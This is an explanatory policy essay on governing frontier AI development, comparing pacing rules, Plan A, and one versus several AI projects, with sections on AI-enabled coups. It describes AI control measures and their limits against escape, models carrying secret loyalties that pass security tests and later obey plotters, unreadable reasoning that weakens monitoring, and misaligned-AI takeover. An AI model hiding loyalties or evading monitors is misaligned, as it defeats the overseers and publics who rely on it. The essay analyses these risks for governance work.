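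None of these rules would produce a pause, because that requires limiting research itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, mentions one such limit in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers would have to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development. In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill went to training, research and internal use, so the limit would cut that share by about 70 percent. But Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling every year. If that continued, a fifth of next year's computing power would be more than two-thirds of this year's, and the company would soon be doing more research than before the limit. A cap on the total amount of research computing would restrict research for longer.

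To enforce either limit, inspectors would have to check what data centers are doing as well as how many chips they contain. A developer could disguise research as work for customers, perhaps by having a subsidiary pose as one. Kokotajlo's team thinks verification is feasible, because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that companies could declare. It estimates that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center. Better algorithms are harder to control, because they get more out of the same chips and researchers can carry the ideas in their heads.

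### What existing rules require

By December 2026, developers faced several sets of safety rules, but the main ones did not limit their speed:

| Rule | Status | Main duties | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | None |
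| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

The EU has the strongest powers of the four. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The power to withdraw a model is the closest thing in these rules to a shared release decision, but it applies only in Europe and doesn't help once someone has published the weights.

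Two other state measures are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that Illinois's SB 315 shares its core priorities with SB 53, the RAISE Act and international approaches, so it probably adds safety duties rather than limiting the pace of AI development. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private organizations to certify developers and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That would give developers a reason to accept audits, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

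A federal law might not change this much. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes that Washington build on the state laws and on the tests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs before models come out. These are reasonable foundations for a minimum standard, but a developer could meet every duty in the table and still go as fast as it liked. Gan made the same point about the White House accord.

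### Plan A

A much more ambitious proposal would slow AI development while keeping many developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that six authors at the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Their scenario, *AI 2040*, describes year by year how the United States and China might do this under an agreement called Plan A. Without the agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2030. The authors recommend this course but put the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 percent.

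Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the text, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments begin by tracking chips. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow new ones from the start. The authors estimate that sales records and similar evidence would locate 98.5 percent of existing ones. Companies move the chips to licensed data centers that both countries audit. Anthropic, DeepSeek and other existing companies still train models there, but under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

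The safety case for this stage rests mainly on control, meaning that the systems couldn't escape or do great harm even if they were misaligned. AI models from other companies and countries monitor each system, guards search people for storage devices, and testers constantly try to break the security. Alexander accepts that these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Developers would need a much better argument before building one, and Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody found such an argument.

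Someone has to judge these arguments, and the *AI 2040 transparency plan* worries most about bad decisions by governments and companies. It says officials today would have to rely on experts at the companies they regulate, because hardly anyone else has access to the latest models. It recommends "total research transparency". Companies would still own their research data centers, but monitoring devices would log the work there, and almost everything except the weights and some data could become public. Anyone could buy computing time in these centers and run experiments on unfinished models.

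To protect the weights, research data centers could send out only about one megabyte per second. If a model's weights filled 10 terabytes, smuggling them out would occupy the whole connection for almost four months, and a public database would contain a copy of everything sent.

Openness would also ease the race between companies, though not as much as a merger would. The paper's example is techniques that let a model reason in a form people can't read, which might improve performance but would make the model harder to monitor. Each company now has a reason to investigate them in case a rival does. If all research were public, each could see that nobody else was trying, and a company that succeeded would share its advantage immediately. Gan's model gives the same result when every developer publishes at once.

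The drawback is that secret projects can read the research too. One very rough guess, by people who say they aren't security experts, is that about 67 percent of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency. The guess falls to about 47 percent if researchers worked inside a secure area and auditors published only redacted reports, and to about 14 percent if researchers had to stay on site and couldn't communicate with anyone outside. Even if defenders could cope with criminals who read the research, a government that wanted to cheat on the agreement would still benefit.

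Another problem, which Tom Davidson raises in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that the deal holds back software while chips keep accumulating, so total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, developers would resume a much faster race than the one they had avoided, because they would have 10,000 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo proposes making the growth reversible. Each country could have kill switches for the other's new chips, or both could build data centers in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less danger of starting a war.

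This would have to work, because the agreement might well fail. In comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the plan's defenders estimate a 50 percent chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040. They see only a 10 percent chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected by then. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, but he defends it as the least bad plan he knows.

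### Preparing to slow down without starting

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are more cautious. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend that governments prepare for it now and decide later. Their version of pacing starts by specifying thresholds at which automated AI research would probably pose severe risks. If developers cross one, the government gives them incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

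This would change what developers work on more than how fast they work. Its effect also depends on the size of the incentives, since a modest subsidy wouldn't persuade a company that expected automated research to win it most of the market.

Fist and colleagues want every measure to be cheap, or useful even if the danger never appears. They also want to avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or slowing the spread of existing AI more than necessary. Their first recommendations are that companies voluntarily publish what they know about how AI progress happens, and that the law cover risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

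The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would supply part of this. Developers would have to explain publicly how they consider risk assessments before using a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require reports on internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could substantially speed up AI research. A government could use these reports to judge when to consider slowing down, which is currently hard for outsiders, but the reports alone wouldn't slow any developer down.

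The two proposals differ most over China. Fist and colleagues would extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, whereas Plan A would let other countries catch up. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that is far behind has less reason to pause, which suggests a drawback to a large lead. But most of Plan A depends on Chinese agreement, while the United States could adopt many of the Institute's recommendations on its own.

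### Designs between one project and many

Some designs centralize only part of the work. For example, one project could do all the largest training runs and assess the resulting models for catastrophic risks, while five or more companies adapted the models, tested them for particular uses and sold them. The law would limit the project to training and assessment. The project would have no domestic rival to race against, and competition among the companies would keep it from charging the public monopoly prices or shaping products for its own benefit.

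Like the provider in Tsoy's model, the project might spend too little on safety because others get much of the benefit, so it would still need a minimum standard and outside reviewers. It would also have the newest models first and could use them to speed up its own research. If companies could make a model far more dangerous by training it further, they would race to do that instead.

Forethought has considered dividing AI by capability instead. An international project would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. This might win more support from industry, but developers may not be able to separate the two kinds of ability. A model that is good at mathematics and programming for customers is probably useful for AI research too.

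Governments could also centralize in stages. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines domestic regulation with an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, and investment would grow gradually depending on the results. It would absorb the remaining projects later, and agreements with adversaries would come last. This order lets governments learn whether they can run such a project before they give up the independent developers, but it delays any agreement with China until the partnership is already large.

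The philosopher Will MacAskill's version of an Intelsat for AGI is more centralized. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founding members. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. In the draft treaty, any training run above 10^27 FLOP would need the project's approval, and inspectors would check that the resulting model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, so private developers would continue to operate, but mostly as contractors.

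The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent, so the United States could just reach two-thirds of the votes if they all agreed. It could also seek votes from later members but would still need at least five of the eight founders. Its partners could therefore stop a deployment but couldn't force one. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centers, though MacAskill suspects the United States might refuse this arrangement.

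A monopoly of this kind could pause development for months at a time, which is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting it. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If so, the extra time is less likely to justify the risks of bureaucracy and concentrated power. He still tentatively prefers the international project to well-regulated private companies.

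### Can regulators keep up?

Regulators may come to serve the companies they oversee, since they depend on those companies for information and often for their next jobs. The transparency plan suggests that companies could audit one another, because each would like to catch a competitor being reckless. But all of them would benefit from weak industry-wide rules. Publishing the evidence is a better safeguard, since an outsider can point out an error that both the company and the regulator would rather ignore. The plan acknowledges that publication could also discourage companies from looking for embarrassing problems in their own models.

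The slowness of regulation may be harder to fix. According to Fist and colleagues, AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. At that rate, if a rule takes two years to write, those capabilities will have grown about 28-fold by the time it applies. A legislature could require safety cases in general terms and let an agency update the details, but the result would then depend heavily on the agency.

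A single project could change its own rules quickly, including by relaxing them. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a centralized American project would need safety rules of its own, including mandatory regular reports and continual checks on whether it was on track to solve alignment. Merging the developers would therefore leave the government with much of the same regulatory work, and the overseers would be less independent because they would belong to the same government as the project's managers.

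National rules also don't bind developers in other countries. This is a good argument for international rules, but not for a national project, which would have the same limitation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

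An international agreement would face the same political obstacles as an international project that included China. Several critics of Plan A doubt that China would accept a deal that kept it behind, or that the United States would accept one that let China catch up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that even if both leaders want an agreement, they need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up on decisions. Without such agencies, a summit produces little more than a way to talk.

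### Is strict regulation centralization under another name?

Rules strong enough to stop a determined developer would give governments a great deal of control. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A's rules as similar to ordinary regulation in other industries, but they are extensive. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need permission, and software in the chips would eventually let either the American or the Chinese government stop the chips from working. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government this worried about superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

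The objection is partly right, because a capability ceiling or a veto over releases takes the final decision away from developers, whoever owns the companies.

Even under a strict authority, separate companies would differ from a single project. Their owners could fund research that officials thought unpromising, as long as it stayed within the authority's limits, and could challenge its decisions in court. If the authority turned out to be a mistake, a government could abolish it and still have several working developers, whereas rebuilding them after a merger would take years.

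Separate staff are another advantage of having several developers. A researcher whose manager ignored a warning could take a job at another company without leaving the field. Regulators who were unsure about a safety case could ask four other teams with comparable experience.

Separate companies can also expose official mistakes. Anthropic, for example, disputed the Fable 5 order by publishing its own tests. If Anthropic had been part of a national project, the people who ran those tests would have worked for the government that gave the order, which could have kept the results secret. A regulator that doesn't build AI also has less reason to hide a developer's failures than a government that owns the project.

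These advantages depend on companies and employees being willing to speak. A developer that needs a new license every year may decide not to criticize the authority that issues it. Longer licenses, published reasons for each decision, appeals to an independent court and legal protection for whistleblowers would all make criticism safer. If the authority also chose the companies' executives, owned their data centers and decided what their staff could publish, the companies would be legally separate but not independent in practice.

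## What does centralization cost if outside threats are manageable?

Merging AI developers into a single project would remove the rivals, outside critics and alternative employers that limit what any one developer can do with its AI. Whoever controlled the project could use it to seize power or keep it. People often accept concentrated power in an emergency, as when a country under invasion declares martial law, and someone who expects terrorists with AI to kill millions might accept it here. If defenders can cope with the terrorists, the case for a single project has to rest on other benefits, such as fewer accidents with misaligned AI, that outweigh the danger from the project itself.

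### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tried to weigh these considerations in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024, updated March 2025). They compared having several Western projects with having only one, formed by merging the existing developers or closing all but the leader. They expected the number of projects to affect racing, information security and the concentration of power.

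They found it hard to predict how centralization would affect racing. A merger would end most racing between Western companies, but teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could have restrained the companies without a merger. Pooling Western computing power might also lengthen the lead over China and leave more time to slow down later. But China might centralize too, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The effect on information security is also unclear, because a single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target.

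The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and no domestic rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Everyone else would probably have worse AI, since a monopoly can keep its best systems for itself when no competitors are pushing it to sell good products early and cheaply. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can't be closely involved with five companies but could be with one project.

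Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, and that anyone very confident it would be good is mistaken. They tentatively judge that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, and they don't expect large benefits to make up for this. They think centralizing would intensify the race with China and so wouldn't greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover, and that regulation could probably control the worst domestic racing.

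They also explain how they could be wrong. It might be possible to secure one project but not several, or several might be too difficult to regulate well. China might lack the computing power to respond to an American merger. Someone might design effective checks on a single project. The danger of AI takeover might outweigh the danger of concentrated power, a comparison they haven't modeled. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people's estimates.

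Hadshar and Davidson disagree with some advocates who consider the comparison pointless because they expect centralization to happen anyway. Rising costs may leave fewer projects but still more than one, and a government can involve itself in AI through defense contracts without merging projects. They think it matters more whether either arrangement is done well than whether there is one project or several, so they would rather improve both.

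### Replies to Hadshar and Davidson

One commenter thought the essay missed the most important consideration, that a merger would greatly slow AI progress. The commenter gave the example of nuclear fusion, which had many projects in the 1960s but stagnated after one approach took most of the government funding. Another reader doubted this explanation, since fusion may have centralized because it was already difficult. If a merger did slow AI down, it would help people who want more time for safety research and hurt those waiting for new medicines.

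Another objection was that concentrated power matters only if people stay in control of AI. If the AI takes over, it makes little difference whether one company or five built it. The case against centralizing therefore depends on a fairly low estimate of takeover risk. This objection seems right, and differing estimates of that risk explain much of the disagreement between people who accept the same facts about racing and power.

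A third commenter questioned whether spreading power is good at all, since nobody wants more countries to have weapons of mass destruction. That comparison holds only if attackers have the advantage over defenders. The spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous because cities can't defend themselves against a nuclear attack. If defenders can keep up with AI-aided attacks, spreading powerful AI is less like spreading nuclear weapons.

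Others worried about who would run an American project. One of them stopped drafting a similar comparison of benefits and drawbacks after considering whom the Trump administration might appoint. If there were only one project, an unsuitable director would decide how safely the whole country develops AI, rather than how safely one company does.

### How one project makes a seizure of power easier

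Coup plotters have usually needed many people's help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies, by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse.

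They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. A project's leaders could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later obey the plotters. A small group could also keep the best AI to itself and use the AI's skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop the group.

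A single project would make it easier to keep exclusive access to the strongest models. If five companies have similar models and someone at one of them plots to seize power, courts, legislators and security agencies can get help from the other four. A monopoly's leaders could sell the public a weaker model and keep the strongest for themselves without losing customers to a competitor.

Secret loyalties would also be harder to find. Suppose an independent team of experts has a 30 percent chance of noticing a hidden loyalty when it inspects a model. If five such teams inspect the model, the chance that at least one notices is 83 percent. That figure is optimistic, because the teams may share blind spots and companies may not let rivals inspect their models. But after a merger, most people able to do the inspection would work for the organization under suspicion.

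The closer connection to the executive branch is probably the most dangerous effect of centralization, because a president already commands the army and the police. A company head planning a coup would have to find armed support, while a president who controlled the only frontier AI project would need only AI systems that obeyed him when people wouldn't.

Having more developers means having more potential plotters. Suppose each leader of a frontier project has a 2 percent chance of attempting a coup. With five developers, an attempt is nearly five times as likely as with one. If rivals' systems keep the success rate down to 10 percent, the chance of a successful coup is about 1 percent. With a single project whose leader would succeed 80 percent of the time, the chance is 1.6 percent. One project is more dangerous on these invented figures, but only because rivals reduce a plotter's chance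 of success more than fivefold. They might not reduce it that much if all five companies sold their systems to the same ministry under the same secret terms.

A coup could also make an accident more likely. One reader of the coup report pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI with a lot of power, and could hardly ask many people to watch it for signs of misalignment without exposing the plot.

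### A developer that refused

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and later insisted on having it for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused two days later. Hegseth then formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

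Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts split on the designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

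Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court likely will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On November 18, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would be especially useful to someone planning a coup, because they replace soldiers and informers who might refuse to help. The dispute isn't evidence that anyone was planning one, and the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic could object publicly to both the weapons and the surveillance, and sue the government, because it was a separate company. If Claude had belonged to a national project, the objection might have been made only in a confidential memo to the official who wanted the weapons.

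Independence was also expensive for Anthropic, which says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed the figure. It still raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share offering on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon because it had many other customers, which a contractor working only for a national AI project would lack.

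Despite the refusal, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A government can also turn to another supplier. If five developers could each provide the same system and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be only 33 percent. Having several developers therefore doesn't give the public a reliable veto over what a government does with AI, but it does make it harder for the government to have the best AI to itself, because a company that refuses can still sell a comparable system to everyone else.

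The Pentagon has a serious argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for its research, said that some military suppliers develop weapons and can't rely on a model that they may not use for that work. An elected government also has a better claim than a company's executives to decide how an army fights, and a supplier that can restrict an army's software has worrying power. Congress could settle by law which uses are acceptable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would protect an army from a supplier's hidden restrictions as well as from hidden loyalties.

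### Whom does strong defense protect?

Strong defense helps whoever already holds power. Before a coup, that is the lawful government, and the plotters have to attack it. After a successful coup, the plotters hold the ministries and data centers, and anyone who wants to remove them has to attack. Strong defense could therefore make coups rarer but let the regimes they install last longer.

Suppose there is a 4 percent chance of a coup with weak defenses, and the resulting regime lasts 15 years on average. With strong defenses the chance is 1 percent, but the regime lasts 100 years on average. The expected time under the regime rises from 0.6 years to one year, even though a coup is only a quarter as likely. Better defense reduces the expected time only if it lowers the chance of a coup by a larger factor than it extends the life of the regime.

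Citizens benefit when people outside the project own the defenses and can run them without its permission. A legislature might have secure computers and its own AI for inspecting government systems, and army units might use models from different suppliers. Some defenses also help a ruler control people more than others do. Vaccines and air filters protect against pathogens without giving a ruler that help. But monitoring that detects terrorist plots can also find people organizing a protest, and robots that guard power stations can also guard a ruler's palace.

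Even when defense keeps pace with attack, a country is much less protected if the single project supplies its defenses. The assumption that defenders can hold off human attackers covers outsiders, but not people who secretly control the defenders' own systems. For example, security software in every ministry might stop all foreign hackers and still obey the project's director. A second developer would be useful even if its models were never better than the first's, because the government could use them to check the first developer's models.

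Other countries are in a better position. If they can protect themselves, or at least their ability to retaliate, then someone who seizes power in the leading country can't easily take over the rest of the world. People could flee abroad, and foreign developers could carry on. But these countries would need defenses that don't depend on the project, and a monopoly might sell its allies only systems it could switch off. Strong defenses in the leading country would also make it harder for outsiders to free it. North Korea's nuclear weapons, for example, discourage other countries from removing its rulers by force.

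### Can design reduce the cost?

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the United States could make a centralized project safer, without taking a position on whether to create one. Congress would set up a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to block the project's decisions. Its membership could follow that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. The Department of Energy must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AI project would have to obey its board. The closest model for that authority is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets binding safety rules for reactors.

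The project's researchers would present a safety case before training a large model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally, and whenever they wanted to give it more access. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord. The longer the halt, the more senior the people who would have to approve it, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

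Employees could also challenge a decision through a dissent channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous, and a three-person panel from outside their chain of command would decide the case. An inspector general with AI expertise would audit the project, and a separate team would work only on estimating its risks.

These measures could prevent many accidents but would do less against an abuse of power. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly so that the board itself doesn't become too powerful, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope. A model that reliably obeyed the president and nobody else might pass a technical safety review, since it would be under human control. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend that the project prepare for an internal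 coup, possibly with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That might stop a rogue director, but it wouldn't help if the coup's leader commanded the military.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting the project, for example by forbidding it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies. The government could also require it to let private companies adapt and sell its models. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a very powerful project would keep to such rules. To stop sharing its models, it would only have to get a policy changed, because a monopoly has no rivals to take its customers.

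Checks work best when one person can't remove them all. Suppose a dangerous use of AI needs approval from three bodies, and each has a 30 percent chance of giving in to pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is under 3 percent. If the president can dismiss the members of all three, that chance may be close to 30 percent.

The risk of a coup is the strongest reason for multilateral control, because an American president can't dismiss the leaders of partner countries. MacAskill's proposed international project would give those partners a joint veto over deployments and access to kill switches in the data centers. The switches would have to work even if soldiers occupied the buildings, and partners would have to use them before the plotters copied the models elsewhere. Shared ownership alone would be weak protection. Foreign shareholders owned most of the Suez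 Canal Company in 1956, but Egypt was still able to take over the canal because it was on Egyptian territory.

Placing some data centers in partner countries would make such a takeover harder, though it would create more places for spies to steal the models. Another idea, which one reader of the Forethought essay attributed to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a coalition whose members coordinate to build several AGIs, each on its own computers. The members could agree on a safe pace and still check one another's systems. This would reduce the danger of a coup more than a single project with good rules would, but only by giving up much of the centralization.

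### How much extra risk is worth accepting?

Suppose several developers together carry an 8 percent risk of a catastrophic accident with misaligned AI, and a single project would carry 5 percent. Merging them is worthwhile only if it adds less than 3 percentage points of other, equally bad risks, such as a permanent dictatorship. If the merger raises the chance of dictatorship from 1 percent to 3 percent, total risk falls by about one point, but if it raises that chance to 5 percent, total risk rises by about the same amount.

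The limit changes if others can contain some of the accidents, or if a seizure of power would be less bad than an accident. Let d be the share of accidents that others contain, and h the harm from a seizure of power compared with an uncontained accident. The most that a merger may add to the risk of a seizure of power, in percentage points, is

(8 − 5) × (1 − d) / h

| Share of accidents contained | Seizure of power as bad as an accident | Half as bad | A quarter as bad |
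|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| 90% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

Only defense against misaligned AI raises d and so makes a merger less useful. If other countries can also protect themselves from whoever seizes power, h may be lower, which makes a merger easier to justify. But others may be better at containing accidents when there are several developers. If they would contain 60 percent of accidents with several developers and only 30 percent with one, the remaining risk of catastrophe from an accident is 3.2 percent with several and 3.5 percent with one. A merger would then raise that risk, so no added risk of dictatorship would be acceptable.

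People who expect accidents to be much more likely can reasonably accept more concentrated power. If the risk with several developers is 50 percent and a merger reduces it by the same proportion as before, to about 31 percent, the limit is about 19 points instead of 3. Hadshar and Davidson's lower estimate of the danger therefore explains part of their opposition. Their doubt that a merger would prevent many accidents matters just as much, because if a merger reduced the risk only from 8 percent to 7.5, the limit would be half a point.

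A merger should also be compared with the best available alternative. If regulation could reduce the risk with several developers from 8 percent to 6, a merger would reduce it by only one more percentage point. To be worthwhile, the merger would have to add less than one point more to the risk of dictatorship than the regulators' powers would.
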